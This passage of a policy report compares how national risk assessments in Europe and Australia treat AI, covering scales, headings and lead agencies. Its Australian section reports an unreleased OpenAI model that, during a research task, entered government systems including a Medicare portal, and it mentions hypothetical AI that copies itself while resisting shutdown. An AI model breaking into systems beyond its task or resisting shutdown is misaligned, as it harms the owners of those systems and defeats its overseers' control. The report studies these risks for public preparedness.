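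Finnish researchers have warned the country about its dependence on AI and said that risk management is not keeping up (Jarmala, 2026, *Tutkijat varoittavat Suomea tekoälyriippuvuudesta*). Many of Finland's critical digital services rely on private and often foreign companies. According to Demokraatti, the November assessment also mentions technological dependence as something a foreign state could use for blackmail. Of the Clingendael Institute's three possible futures for the Netherlands, dependence on American or Chinese AI received the highest harm ratings.

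### What operators of critical infrastructure must do

The project's other task, the risk assessment for critical infrastructure, follows from EU rules on essential services and does not appear to be public in full. The Finnish law that implements these rules also gives duties to operators. *Critical Infrastructure Protection and Crisis Resilience Act*, a government page on the law, lists the main ones: a critical operator must assess its risks, write a resilience plan and take measures to make its services more resilient. It must also report any anomaly that may disrupt an essential service. The government cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as another reason for such protection, and it planned to approve a national plan for the work in January 2026.

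These duties could bring AI accidents to officials' attention even if the national scenarios were written with only attackers in mind. A grid company that uses AI to balance supply and demand can hardly assess its risks without asking what happens when the AI makes a mistake. If operators noted in their reports when AI had contributed to a disruption, officials would also have an incident record like the one the Clingendael researchers wanted for the Netherlands. It would mostly contain minor failures, though, so it would be of limited use for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

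### Four versions of 2035

*Cybersecurity scenarios 2035* (2026) is a foresight report from Traficom, the Finnish Transport and Communications Agency. Work on it ran from autumn 2024 to spring 2026. More than 200 experts took part, from the National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign counterparts, companies, universities, public administration and civil society.

The agency used four workshops, two surveys and eighteen interviews to ask participants what could change cybersecurity by 2035. They identified developments including AI, quantum computing, supply chains, geopolitics and the power of large technology companies. Traficom chose eight of the most influential developments and set out several directions each might take. It combined these directions into four worlds, called Torchbearer, Fragmentation, Two Realms and Data Empires.

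In Torchbearer, AI falls short of expectations. Companies cannot make the first wave of large language models profitable, nobody solves the models' tendency to make things up, and investors withdraw. A financial crisis hits the United States. Europe does fairly well with smaller models trained on high-quality data for limited tasks. AI agents handle everyday errands, but their access is restricted and operators can always override them.

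In this future, AI misuse grows even after AI fails commercially. When the boom ends, the market fills with cheap processors and spare computing capacity, which criminals and hostile states can also afford. Deepfakes improve, and large amounts of disinformation spread outside the EU's regulated online spaces. Planners would miss this possibility if they assumed that misuse depends only on how quickly the leading companies advance.

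By late 2026, the limited autonomy in Torchbearer looked like a reversal of current trends. Traficom's *Cybersecurity in the first half of 2026* (2026) called the overall situation in Finland stable but named AI in attacks as one of the agency's key concerns. In December the agency warned that autonomous tools were speeding up attacks and leaving defenders less time to respond, according to The New Finland's *AI-driven data breaches detected in Finland* (2026). Torchbearer may still be useful to planners, who could otherwise assume that AI will only become more capable and more widespread.

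Traficom covers how AI develops and spreads in each of the four worlds, but the worlds can't be placed on a grid of likelihood and impact. Traficom compares them by features such as the level of geopolitical conflict, the strictness of cyber regulation and how widely people adopt new technology, none of which measures harm. It also doesn't choose a most likely world, and expects that the real 2035 will probably combine parts of several.

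The method resembles that of the Clingendael researchers, but the Finns look about nine years ahead rather than three to five and include a scenario in which AI progress stalls. Traficom also intends the scenarios to support a cybersecurity threat assessment under Finland's national strategy, and it adds tools that organisations can use in their own preparations. Before emergency planners could score Torchbearer, someone would still have to pick an event within it, such as a deepfake of the prime minister during a power cut.

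### Estonia's scale

Estonia's Government Office compiles the national risk assessment from the work of other authorities. The office's *Methodology* divides the assessment into four parts: the general environment and emerging risks, threat assessments, analyses of individual sectors, and analyses by municipalities. All 79 local governments contribute studies of services such as water, district heating and local roads.

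AI could appear in any of the first three parts. In the first, the Government Office describes trends in areas such as health, climate, cyberspace and the economy, but does not list AI among them. The Information System Authority analyses cyber threats, which would include AI-assisted hacking. The sector analyses cover digital infrastructure, energy, health and banking, where the failure of an AI system would matter. The public version consists of summaries, and readers who want more detail have to ask the authority that supplied the analysis.

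Estonia's likelihood scale is unusual because it defines each class both by the probability that a hazard becomes a crisis within two years and by the period in which the hazard is expected to become one.

| Class | Chance of a crisis within two years | Or a crisis in |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable | 0–20% | More than 20 years |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 10–20 years |
| Likely | 41–60% | 5–10 years |
| Very likely | 61–80% | 1–5 years |
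| Definite | 81–100% | Less than a year, or already under way |

Estonia's lowest probability class, "improbable", is very wide. It would include an AI-assisted attack on a bank with a 10% chance of causing a crisis within two years. If the yearly chance stays the same, the chance over five years is about 23%, which the Dutch analysts would call likely. AI could also make an attack a hundred times more probable, from 0.1% to 10%, without moving it out of the lowest Estonian class.

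The second definition makes the scale more useful for slow developments. If Estonian officials expected AI-driven hacking to cause a crisis in twelve years, they could class it as unlikely, one step above the bottom, even if they saw almost no chance of a crisis in the next two years. They would have to agree on a date, though, which may be as hard as agreeing on a probability. The Dutch analysts had to put such a danger in an unscored category because their scale stops at five years.

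The impact assessment is a bigger obstacle for the most extreme AI risks. The Government Office bases each hazard's impact on the most likely crisis scenarios and focuses on realistic, reasonably foreseeable situations. If the hazard were "misuse or failure of AI", officials would probably assess something like a wave of fraud or a failed software update. Loss of control over AI would hardly affect the result, because few officials would call it the most likely form of crisis. In the sector analyses, authorities consider the "most probable worst-case" impacts, which leaves room for more severe scenarios, but these analyses cover hazards already in the national assessment.

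This approach is practical because a rescue service with a limited budget has good reason to prepare for the crisis it will probably face, and officials can describe that crisis with some confidence. However, two hazards can receive the same ranking if their typical crises are similar, even when their worst cases are very different.

### Security agencies in Sweden, Norway and Denmark

Government and security agency documents from Sweden, Norway and Denmark show how officials deal with AI or with hostile states, but not whether AI appears in those countries' national risk assessments.

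In July 2026, the Swedish government told the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency FRA, to coordinate and strengthen work on cybersecurity connected with AI. The announcement, Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen agerar för att stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026), ties the order to the development of new AI models. In September, the government said in Regeringskansliet's *Sveriges cybersäkerhet ska stärkas med AI* (2026) that it also intended to have FRA and the armed forces develop AI-supported protection.

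Within two months, the government had responded to AI as both a danger and a defence. If attackers and defenders both get better tools, the chance of a successful attack could rise or fall, and an assessor who counted only the attackers' gains would overstate the risk. How soon each side adopts the tools may matter more than which side eventually gains more from them. An attacker needs to find only one organisation without the new defences, and small municipalities and water companies may take years to adopt them.

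The centre's advice suggests that it sees AI mostly as something that speeds up cyberattacks. In CERT-SE's *NCSC* (2026), a weekly bulletin from late November, it wrote that AI makes attacks faster and more effective, which makes systematic, basic security work even more important. An organisation that already updates its software and trains its staff would do more of the same. This advice fits AI's role as a driver of cyberattacks, but it would help little if an AI system went wrong without an attacker.

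In Norway, three services publish threat and risk assessments early each year: the Norwegian Intelligence Service, the Police Security Service and the National Security Authority (NSM). When they presented the 2026 assessments, the justice minister said they help public bodies and companies strengthen their resilience, according to the Norwegian Government. An annual publication can cover a new AI model much sooner than the Finnish assessment, which was last updated after a gap of almost four years.

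The yearly documents have a narrower purpose, however. NSM's *Risiko 2026* (2026) describes the agency's main job as improving protection against espionage, sabotage, terrorism and hybrid threats. All of these are deliberate, so an AI error in a hospital would fall outside that job.

Norway's civil protection directorate prepares the country's crisis scenarios, which cover natural hazards, accidents and attacks. Pursiainen and Rød found that Norwegian analysts used historical data for natural hazards and expert judgement for attacks. AI accidents have no long historical record and involve no attacker, so analysts could perhaps start from failures of other complex systems, such as the software of a power station or a payment network.

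Denmark divides the work similarly. The Emergency Management Agency wrote the national assessment that Pursiainen and Rød examined, while military intelligence follows hostile states. In September 2026 the military intelligence service warned of a growing threat from Russia (Lankinen, 2026, *Tanskan tiedustelupalvelu varoittaa jyrkästi voimistuvasta Venäjän uhasta*). Such a warning gives Danish planners a reason to prepare for sabotage, but they cannot decide from it alone whether AI should be a separate risk.

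### Does preparing for attack decide where AI goes?

Finland's case gives some support to the idea that officials view AI through the threats they already work on. When the ministry published its new assessment, a security service official explained the effect of AI in terms of attackers and defenders, and the press gave cyberattacks as the example. Officials also found hybrid influence the hardest threat to counter. An official who works on Russian hacking will naturally ask first how AI helps the hackers.

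But Dutch analysts put AI in much the same place in their 2022 assessment. Experts had finished scoring its scenarios just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and one scenario already combined deepfakes with Russian disinformation. The Netherlands has no border with Russia and had not organised its whole assessment around war. Hacking and disinformation may have been the easiest AI risks to imagine because both were already on the list and specialists already worked on them.

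Countries may also class AI as a cyber threat simply because cyber specialists are the first officials to notice it, whether or not the country expects a war. Sweden's July order is consistent with this. The government linked the order to new AI models and gave the work to its existing cybersecurity centre, which happens to belong to an intelligence agency. In Estonia, which unlike Sweden borders Russia, a civilian authority analyses cyber threats, while the intelligence and security services deal with military and other hostile threats.

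Preparation for war may have more influence on whether officials see a need for a separate AI entry. Finnish planners want power, payments and water to keep working after sabotage, a storm or a missile strike, and much of what they do would also help after an AI accident. Backup generators, for example, work regardless of why the grid failed, which is a reasonable argument against adding a new risk for every possible cause.

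It works less well for tasks that depend on the cause. Before crews can safely reconnect a power station, someone may have to establish that an AI system caused the failure, find the company that runs it, and have the authority to order it shut down. A country with excellent shelters and fuel reserves could still have failed to decide who would do this.

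## Do Ireland, Belgium or Germany give AI an entry of its own?

Ireland gives AI its own entry but does not score it. "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" is one of 24 headings in the Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024*, an overview of strategic risks. Belgium's National Crisis Centre lists AI among emerging risks that could affect all other risks. German federal agencies study a few scenarios in depth, but it is unclear whether any recent scenario concerns AI.

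### Two Irish assessments with the same name

Ireland has two documents called the National Risk Assessment. The Department of the Taoiseach, the prime minister's office, writes the overview that lists AI. The Department of Defence produces the other, which scores likelihood and impact in the usual way, and Ireland uses it to meet its EU reporting duty. The OECD's *Country case study* on Ireland compares the two.

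| | Taoiseach's overview | Defence assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Public and political debate about strategic risks | Planning for emergencies that need national coordination |
| Intended frequency | Every year | Every three years |
| Published in 2024 | 24 risks (September) | 22 risks (March) |
| Method | Draft list, literature review, public consultation | Expert groups score likelihood and impact |
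| AI | Own entry, not scored | Unclear |

The government introduced the overview in 2014, after the financial crisis, to guard against "group think". For each edition, a steering group from all the departments drafts a list of risks, reviews the literature and asks the public what is missing. The Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2021/2022* (2022) states that neither the order of the risks nor the level of detail implies a ranking. AI is listed first among the five technological risks of 2024, ahead of energy security and cybersecurity, but this doesn't mean that the government considers it the most dangerous. The overview makes no recommendations and gives no department responsibility for a risk. The OECD researchers note that readers have to set their own priorities.

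The Irish list is much broader than the Dutch or Finnish ones, with entries for housing, the public finances, demographic change and Northern Ireland. It also covers slow, long-term changes, which the Finnish scenarios and the scored Dutch ones do not. This made it easier to include AI, because Irish officials first worried about it as a threat to jobs. If AI replaced office workers over fifteen years, it could do a great deal of harm without causing a sudden emergency.

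### From job losses to deepfakes

Ireland's 2017 assessment had an entry for "Disruptive technology trends", listed alongside data theft and nuclear contamination in a one-page summary for parliament, the Oireachtas Library & Research Service's *National Risk Assessment 2017* (2017). The 2018 edition, recorded by parliament as the Department of the Taoiseach's *National Risk Assessment* (2019), had the same heading. In that edition, officials discussed technology chiefly as a threat to employment. They thought workers with less education were most exposed to automation, but added that more highly skilled jobs could also be at risk as AI developed.

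They cited very different estimates of the number of jobs at risk. A study commissioned by the OECD put 8% of Irish jobs at high risk, while the consultancy PwC estimated that automation could take 31% by the mid-2030s. With 2.5 million jobs in the country, that would mean 200,000 jobs in the first case and 775,000 in the second. The studies used different methods, and an official choosing an impact class could have reached a very different answer from each. The department could cite both because the overview has no scores.

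The department also counted missed opportunities as risks, including failing to take economic advantage of disruptive technologies and introducing them too slowly in the public sector. An emergency planner would be unlikely to list slow adoption alongside a pandemic, but a prime minister's office has to consider prosperity as well as safety. This makes the entry harder to interpret, because adopting AI faster could reduce one of its risks while increasing another.

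By the 2021/22 edition, officials had shortened the heading to "Disruptive technology". They described AI, big data and machine learning as major drivers of automation, and cited an OECD forecast that two in five Irish jobs faced a significant risk of automation within two decades. They still treated AI as a driver of a risk to employment, but gave cybersecurity a separate entry.

The emphasis changed in August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when officials began to discuss generative AI. They warned that malicious users could create disinformation, deepfakes and conspiracy theories that might distort markets, undermine social cohesion or cause political instability, according to Hot Press' *National Risk Assessment report outlines challenges facing Ireland* (2023). They still expected automation to displace or reshape jobs. The heading remained "Disruptive technology", so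 the list of 25 risks did not show that AI had become a concern for political stability too.

The following year, AI replaced disruptive technology in the heading. From 22 April to 17 May 2024, the government asked the public whether to add, change or remove any risks. *The National Risk Assessment 2024 Public Consultation* (Department of the Taoiseach, 2024) still used the 2023 list, with "Disruptive technology" among the technological risks. The new heading appeared in the final list that September.

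The government said it had updated the overview to reflect both the submissions and recent developments in Ireland and abroad, so either the public or officials could have proposed the change. Officials had already written about the dangers of generative AI a year before, and the total number of risks fell from 25 to 24. The new entry therefore looks more like an existing risk renamed than a new one.

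A new name can still be useful, because a member of parliament can point to the entry when asking what the government is doing about AI. That would have been harder when AI was one of several disruptive technologies. Officials also have an obvious place to add new dangers. But the heading still combines AI with other technologies, and it doesn't specify which dangers the government means, which could be anything from lost jobs to a catastrophic AI scenario.

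The government says the overview drew early attention to Brexit, housing shortages and pandemics. It raised Brexit in the 2014 edition and housing in 2015, according to Ní Aodha's *AI could displace jobs and undermine social cohesion, report warns*. This suggests that the process can identify important problems early, but housing was still on the list in 2024, so early identification evidently did not solve that problem.

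The overview was meant to appear every year, which would have let officials keep up with AI better than a three-year cycle does. But there was no edition in 2025, the first gap apart from the pandemic, according to The Irish Times' *Government has not published risk assessment since 2024 despite rising global tensions* (2026). The government had expected to publish one by the end of 2025. In March 2026 the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, told parliament that the 2024 assessment remained valid and that his department hoped to produce the next one later in the year. It is unclear whether the new edition has come out.

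Martin's view that the 2024 edition remains valid is easier to defend for the headings than for the text under them. Housing, climate change and AI are still reasonable concerns for an Irish government. But AI has changed a lot in two years, and even an accurate account of what deepfakes and chatbots could do in 2024 would now be a poor guide to the danger.

### How AI could reach the scored Irish assessment

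The Department of Defence published its assessment in March 2024, six months before AI appeared in the heading of the Taoiseach's overview. The department's experts scored 22 key risks in four categories: civil, natural, technological and transportation. In a written answer recorded by the Oireachtas (2024), Ireland's parliament, the defence minister said the four risks with the highest probability and impact were antimicrobial-resistant infection, a pandemic, a cyberattack and disruption to critical supply chains.

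The department also identified emerging risks but did not score them. It considered them not yet mature enough to assess with its usual method, according to the Government of Ireland's *Tánaiste publishes results of National Risk Assessment 2023* (2024), an announcement by the deputy prime minister. It is unclear whether these risks include AI.

An emerging risk can later move onto the scored list. A government department that finds one describes it on a standard form and reports it to the Government Task Force on Emergency Planning. At each meeting, the responsible department says whether the risk has gone away, is still developing or is ready for formal assessment. If it is ready, a group of experts can score it. Defence officials also check the Taoiseach's overview for strategic risks that could become national emergencies. The 2024 heading could therefore prompt them to look at AI, even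 though it has no score.

The OECD researchers found two weaknesses in this process that are particularly relevant to AI. The first is that each expert group looks for emerging risks in its own field, so a danger that spans several fields, such as many services relying on one AI supplier, might go unreported.

The second weakness is the Department of Defence's definition of an emerging risk as one that is not ready for full assessment but is likely to emerge in the medium to long term. The researchers objected that this confuses new risks with distant ones, and that some new risks develop within days. For example, a company could release an AI model that finds security flaws far better than earlier ones, and criminals could be using it that same week. Specialists might not understand the danger well enough to score it with much confidence, but they would have no reason to think it was years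 away.

The central planners also have limited knowledge of how carefully each department looks for new risks. One official told the OECD that they lacked "reach inside in the departments" to see who was doing the forecasting or how much expertise those people had. If nobody in a department followed AI, the task force might receive no report about it and wrongly conclude that AI posed little risk.

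Irish officials already give each of the 22 key risks a confidence level that reflects the quality and quantity of the data. They could score an AI scenario the same way and mark the result as low confidence. Leaving AI off the matrix could mislead a minister. A poor estimate could also mislead a minister who looked only at its place on the matrix, which is a good reason to print the confidence level beside it.

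Antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes gradually become harder to treat, shows that a slow development can be scored. Irish experts placed resistant infection among their four highest risks, while Dutch analysts class resistance as a latent threat and do not score it. Whether a danger is scored or described in words therefore depends partly on the assessors. It also depends on data. In its 2021/22 overview, the Irish government could cite an estimate of 700,000 deaths a year worldwide from drug-resistant diseases, but there is no comparable count for AI.

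A score would also affect what happens after the assessment. Irish rules list fifty types of emergency and name a lead department for each. Each of the eight lead departments needs a specific plan for every risk on its list and a general plan for other crises. If a faulty AI system disrupted hospitals, the health department would presumably take charge. It is less obvious which department would lead if the same system failed in hospitals, banks and power stations at once.

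Practising for such a failure would be one way to find out. The OECD rated Ireland as leading in identifying emerging risks but only "nascent", its lowest grade, in holding exercises for them. One official asked the researchers, "How do you exercise an emerging risk?" Planners could start without knowing exactly how AI will develop. They could tell officials from three departments that an AI supplier's service had failed, give each a different part of the information, and see how long they take to agree on who is in charge.

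### AI among Belgium's emerging risks

Belgium's National Crisis Centre also uses scores. Experts identified 32 key risks within ten themes for its 2018 to 2023 assessment, according to the centre's *Belgian National Risk Assessment*. The centre presents each result as a circle, with impact in the upper half and probability in the lower half. The circle also lets readers compare the harm to people, society, the environment and the economy. The centre warns that an improbable risk can still occur and that nobody can ever rule out a catastrophe.

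This avoids hiding different kinds of harm in a single impact score, which would be useful for assessing AI risks. A deepfake campaign before an election might seriously harm society but barely affect the environment, while a failed AI system at a chemical plant might do the opposite.

The centre now prepares its assessment every three years. In the latest one, it concluded that overall risk had risen since the previous assessment, according to the technology news site ITdaily. It regards cyberattacks as one of the most real threats to the country, partly because of tensions with Russia and in the Middle East, and also warns about disinformation.

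The centre classes AI as an emerging risk, separate from these threats, according to The Brussels Times' *Cyberattacks, fake news and climate change*. It lists AI, the Internet of Things (everyday devices with an internet connection) and 5G mobile networks as possible technological risks, and polarisation and the erosion of privacy as societal ones. The centre considers these emerging risks less well studied than the others. It thinks they do not yet pose a real danger to Belgian society but may affect every other risk, for better or worse.

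AI is therefore on a Belgian list by name, but the centre treats it as a driver. It is unclear whether experts also scored it, but the centre's description makes this seem unlikely, since it would be hard to estimate the impact of something whose effects could be good or bad and whose direction nobody knows.

The category combines two reasons for caution, that researchers know little about these risks and that the risks are not yet dangerous. Both could be true of AI, but a lack of knowledge about AI is not evidence that it is not yet dangerous. The centre's views on AI and cyberattacks also conflict somewhat. If AI can affect every other risk, and cyberattacks are already among the most serious, AI may already be doing harm through them. The statement that AI poses no real danger yet makes more sense if it refers only to harm that AI causes by itself.

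AI is also less predictable than 5G, although the two share a category. A 5G network carries data, and engineers have a fairly good idea of what it will be able to do when they build it. Developers may discover some of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and users may find others later. AI could also worsen polarisation, another risk in the same category, and polarisation could make disinformation more effective. An assessor who looked only at AI's direct effect on disinformation would miss this indirect effect.

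The Belgian experts could show AI's influence without creating an AI scenario. They could score each key risk twice, once for present conditions and once for a Belgium in which attackers, companies and public services all use AI widely. With 32 risks, this would mean 64 pairs of scores instead of 32. Many scores might not change. AI does not make an earthquake more likely, for example, though better software might help rescuers find survivors. The largest differences between the two sets of scores would show planners where AI mattered most.

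### Germany's detailed scenarios

German federal agencies analyse fewer scenarios and describe each in much greater detail. In 2012, they analysed a pandemic caused by a fictional virus similar to SARS. They have also analysed a storm surge, an accident at a nuclear power station and a drought. It is unclear whether they have since analysed a scenario about AI.

Even if they have not, they may still consider AI a risk. An agency that can study only one or two events at a time has to leave out many serious risks, and it may choose an event because good data are available or because it has not studied that type before. Leaving AI out of a list of a hundred risks would be stronger evidence about officials' views than leaving it out of a series of ten.

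The German method would still be a good way to study an AI accident. Officials could follow a failure hour by hour, asking when a hospital first notices that something is wrong, whether its staff can work without the system, who calls the supplier, and what happens if the supplier is abroad and does not answer. A heading such as Ireland's doesn't require anyone to answer these questions. But a detailed study takes a lot of work, and its conclusions might apply only to the system the officials had imagined, so they would have to choose features that many AI systems share, such as dependence on a remote data centre.

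### What reaches the European level

The European Commission compiles overviews of the risks facing the EU, using the summaries that governments send it. The first, in 2014, drew on 18 national assessments, which together identified 25 hazards. It concentrated on the twelve that countries addressed most often, according to Pursiainen and Rød. The second, in 2017, drew on all 28 EU members at the time and three other countries. It included more about trends and how one disaster can lead to another, but the Commission still organised it by hazard.

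AI could easily go uncounted in this process. Suppose all 27 of today's members discuss AI in their cyberattack scenarios, but none gives it an entry of its own. A count of hazards would show 27 countries concerned about cyberattacks and none about AI. If instead only ten members mentioned AI, but each listed it separately, it would look like a more common concern even though fewer governments had written about it. The Commission could avoid this by also counting the drivers that countries mention, and a discussion of trends like its 2017 one would be a natural place to report them.

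Ireland's AI entry might not reach the Commission either. It appears in an overview from the office of the Taoiseach (prime minister), which lists AI among the country's 24 strategic risks, but the assessment that follows the EU's reporting rules comes from the Department of Defence. Unless defence officials add AI to that assessment, the summary Ireland sends to the Commission could omit it.

The overviews can change when countries' concerns change. The hazards that Pursiainen and Rød list as new in 2017 include migration crises, antimicrobial resistance and space weather, meaning solar storms that can damage satellites and power grids. Space weather is an encouraging precedent for including extreme AI risks, because severe solar storms are rare and hard to predict. But scientists have observed the sun for centuries and understand how a storm can overload a transformer, while they know much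 less about loss of control over AI.

Both overviews also came out years before generative AI became widely available, so they are little help in judging the Commission's current view of that technology. In March 2025 the Commission announced a comprehensive assessment of risks and threats as part of its Preparedness Union Strategy, a plan for crises of all kinds. It is unclear whether a first edition has appeared, or what place AI has in it.

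An assessment of both risks and threats could cover AI more fully than many national documents do, because people who assessed hostile acts and accidents together would have less reason to leave loss of control over AI for others to assess.

They could also study failures that affect many countries at once. If hospitals in fifteen countries depended on the same AI supplier, each government might plan for an outage at home and expect help from its neighbours through the EU's civil protection mechanism. If the supplier failed, all fifteen would request doctors and equipment on the same day, and many of their neighbours would have none to spare.

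## How do Australia and New Zealand treat AI?

Australia does not appear to publish a ranking of all its national risks. Its nearest equivalent lists hazards and the agency that would coordinate the response to each, but does not include AI. New Zealand publishes a list of 28 national risks, one of which covers AI together with other new technologies, but keeps the detailed assessments secret. The public in both countries can find some information about who is responsible for AI, but almost none about where it ranks.

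### Thirteen hazards in alphabetical order

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet maintains Australia's main policy for emergencies, the *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024). The framework gives each named hazard a lead minister, a senior official and an agency to coordinate the federal response. States and territories respond first to incidents within their borders. The federal government helps when they ask, when a crisis is too big for them, or when it affects several of them.

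| Hazard | Coordinating agency |
|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | Home Affairs (National Office of Cyber Security) |
| Biosecurity crises | Agriculture department |
| Energy supply crises | Energy and climate department |
| Natural disasters | National Emergency Management Agency |
| Public health crises | Health department |
| Security incidents other than terrorism | Home Affairs |
| Terrorist incidents | Home Affairs |
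| Offshore petroleum incidents | Industry and resources department |
| International crises | Foreign affairs department |
| Terrorism at sea | Border Force (Maritime Border Command) |
| Radiological and nuclear incidents | Radiation protection agency |
| Space weather | National Emergency Management Agency |
| Transport incidents | Transport department |
| Novel or ambiguous hazards | National Emergency Management Agency, by default |

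PM&C lists the thirteen named hazards alphabetically, so cyber incidents come first, and puts the catch-all category at the end. The list includes very rare hazards, such as meteorite strikes, which come under natural disasters.

The framework has no scores because its purpose is different from that of a national risk assessment. It covers preparation for an imminent crisis, the response, relief and early recovery, and leaves prevention and long-term risk reduction to other policies. Officials also sort crises into four tiers by how much coordination they need, with the highest tier for extreme to catastrophic crises. The tiers therefore don't help predict which hazard will cause the next crisis.

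Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) defines a crisis as an event that needs an immediate federal response outside normal business. The cause may be natural, human or technological, so an AI accident could qualify. A gradual loss of office jobs to AI, the concern that first led Ireland to include the technology in its overview, would not.

The National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) is the obvious place to look for a ranking. It coordinates the response to natural disasters and space weather, maintains guidance for agencies that write emergency plans, and runs a national programme of exercises. None of this work requires NEMA to compare AI with hazards such as floods, and it is unclear whether it does so privately.

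The list of hazards can change fairly quickly. PM&C reviews the framework every year and added an annex on cyber incidents only in September 2023. PM&C says the September 2025 version, still current in August 2026, contained only minor administrative updates.

### Who would lead on an AI incident?

The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (December 2025) said that AI would probably worsen existing national security risks and create new, unknown threats. The government intended to handle major AI incidents through existing arrangements, including the crisis framework, and promised to consider how the framework should apply to harm from AI so that everyone would know their role.

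Several bodies already had some responsibility for AI, but none had the role of taking charge during an AI emergency. Home Affairs leads national security policy on AI and coordinates a group of agencies that looks at AI and synthetic biology. A new AI Safety Institute was to test AI systems and share what it learned about their dangers. Health, transport and financial regulators kept responsibility for AI in their own fields.

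The lead agency for an AI incident in Australia would depend on what the AI had done. If officials called the event a cyber incident, Home Affairs would coordinate the response under the Australian Cyber Response Plan. If no existing plan fitted, NEMA would take charge until PM&C and the other agencies agreed on a better-placed agency, based on where the harm was occurring. There would therefore always be a lead agency, but officials might have to spend the first hours deciding which one.

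The most detailed criticism of this arrangement is *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), published in *The Strategist*, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. It argues that AI incidents fit none of the listed hazards and that officials would treat them as cyber incidents out of habit. Cyber plans deal with the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data, and a chatbot can coach someone through making a biological weapon without breaching any of these. The article also mentions AI that copies itself while resisting shutdown, where the harm comes from the system's own behaviour rather than from a break-in.

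After an attack involving a chatbot, Australia's Department of Home Affairs would take charge under the counter-terrorism plan. But the best time to act would be before the attack, when the chatbot company could still cut off the user, and at that point there would be no terrorist incident to coordinate a response to.

The example of self-copying AI is weaker. PM&C defines a cyber incident as any "unwanted or unexpected" event that could affect a network, a system or the information in it, so an incident doesn't need a human attacker. An AI system that copied itself onto other people's computers would surely qualify, as would a faulty update that took a hospital's AI offline. The cyber category covers more AI accidents than the paper suggests, although the cyber specialists who responded might know little about how to shut down a self-copying AI.

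Their suggestion that AI might manipulate financial markets exposes a different gap, because PM&C did not intend the framework for financial and economic crises, which the government manages mainly through policy. If AI trading systems caused a market crash without breaching any network, the Treasury and the financial regulators would presumably deal with it under separate arrangements.

One proposal is for the Australian government to list AI incidents as a hazard and write a plan for them. The proposal cites China, whose national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. An Australian plan would specify in advance who could restrict access to an AI model, roll back an update or isolate an affected system. Many of the companies involved are abroad, so the plan would also need overseas contacts, especially in the United States.

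Australia has a separate plan for solar storms, even though it also has plans for energy and cyber emergencies. A separate plan could also suit AI, because the people who understand the cause of an AI emergency are different from the people who repair the damage.

### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into Australian government systems, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The model was doing an internet research task and its activity was misaligned, meaning it went against its developers' intentions, according to PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for a review of the incident. It reached data at Services Australia, which runs the portal, and three other systems.

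*Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found out about the breach in August and told the government in mid-September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident minor in terms of privacy, because there was no sign that the model had obtained anyone's personal details, but said that a similar event elsewhere could be more serious.

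The cyber category worked well enough in this case. Something had entered systems without permission, and officials called it a cyber incident even though no person had ordered the break-in. The bigger problem was that nobody in the Australian government knew about it for almost three months. A new hazard category would not have changed that, but *The Strategist*'s other recommendation, that officials get to know AI companies before a crisis, looks sensible in hindsight.

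The incident was also far less severe than a catastrophic AI scenario. The model acted against its developers' intentions, but nothing suggests that they were unable to stop it, so the incident does not meet the definition of loss of control. Still, it gives Australian assessors a real case of an AI system causing a security incident at a government agency by itself, which most of their European counterparts had to imagine.

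The Australian government first ordered departments to check the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). This would help against any intruder, human or AI. The review also covered matters specific to AI, including who should report an incident, to whom, and how officials should pass the warning to more senior officials.

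On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but did not release the findings. One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Another is to find ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting companies that disclose them. A third is to consider a criminal offence for AI developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. None of the three would put a particular agency in charge of an AI emergency. The government has also proposed an AI safety regulator and plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

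The near misses could matter most for a future risk assessment. If Australia learned of forty failed break-ins by AI systems for every successful one, assessors would have the start of the record they lack for AI. They would have to interpret it carefully, because companies might report more incidents only because the law had changed, and the increase would look like a rise in the danger.

### AI in the intelligence service's threat assessments

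The head of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic intelligence service, gives a public threat assessment each year. In February 2025, Director-General Mike Burgess used it to declassify parts of ASIO's outlook to 2030. Burgess (2025) predicted in *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025* that AI would help foreign governments with espionage and interference, and would produce disinformation and deepfakes that erode trust in institutions. He treated AI as a driver of threats, much as the Dutch services had two months earlier.

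Burgess says less about AI in his latest speech, given on 24 June 2026 and reprinted in *The changing Australian threat landscape* (Gunaratna, 2026). He mentions it once, as a tool that ASIO itself is adopting. He spends most of the speech on terrorism after the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025, Iranian-directed arson, pressure on people in Australia to return to their countries of birth, and spying on the AUKUS submarine project. He also describes state hackers who had entered an infrastructure company's network and were preparing to sabotage it, but does not say whether they used AI.

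Burgess, ASIO's director-general, chose what to tell the public, and the agency's full assessments are classified. The speech therefore doesn't show that ASIO had stopped worrying about AI. Burgess also included advances in technology among the developments that affect Australia's security.

The OpenAI model entered the government systems in the same month as the speech, almost three months before the government knew about it. Even if ASIO had known, the incident would not have fitted clearly within its legal remit, which covers seven subjects: espionage, foreign interference, politically motivated violence, communal violence, sabotage, attacks on the defence system, and serious threats to border integrity. All of them concern what people, groups or foreign states do, and an AI system breaking into a health portal without anyone asking it to is not obviously espionage or sabotage.

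The closest the speech comes to a score is the national terrorism threat level, which was "probable". Burgess complained that this understated the danger. ASIO needs intelligence about a specific attack to raise the level to "expected", the next one up, and it had none. He compared the situation to climate change, which makes extreme weather more likely but doesn't let forecasters predict when a particular storm will come.

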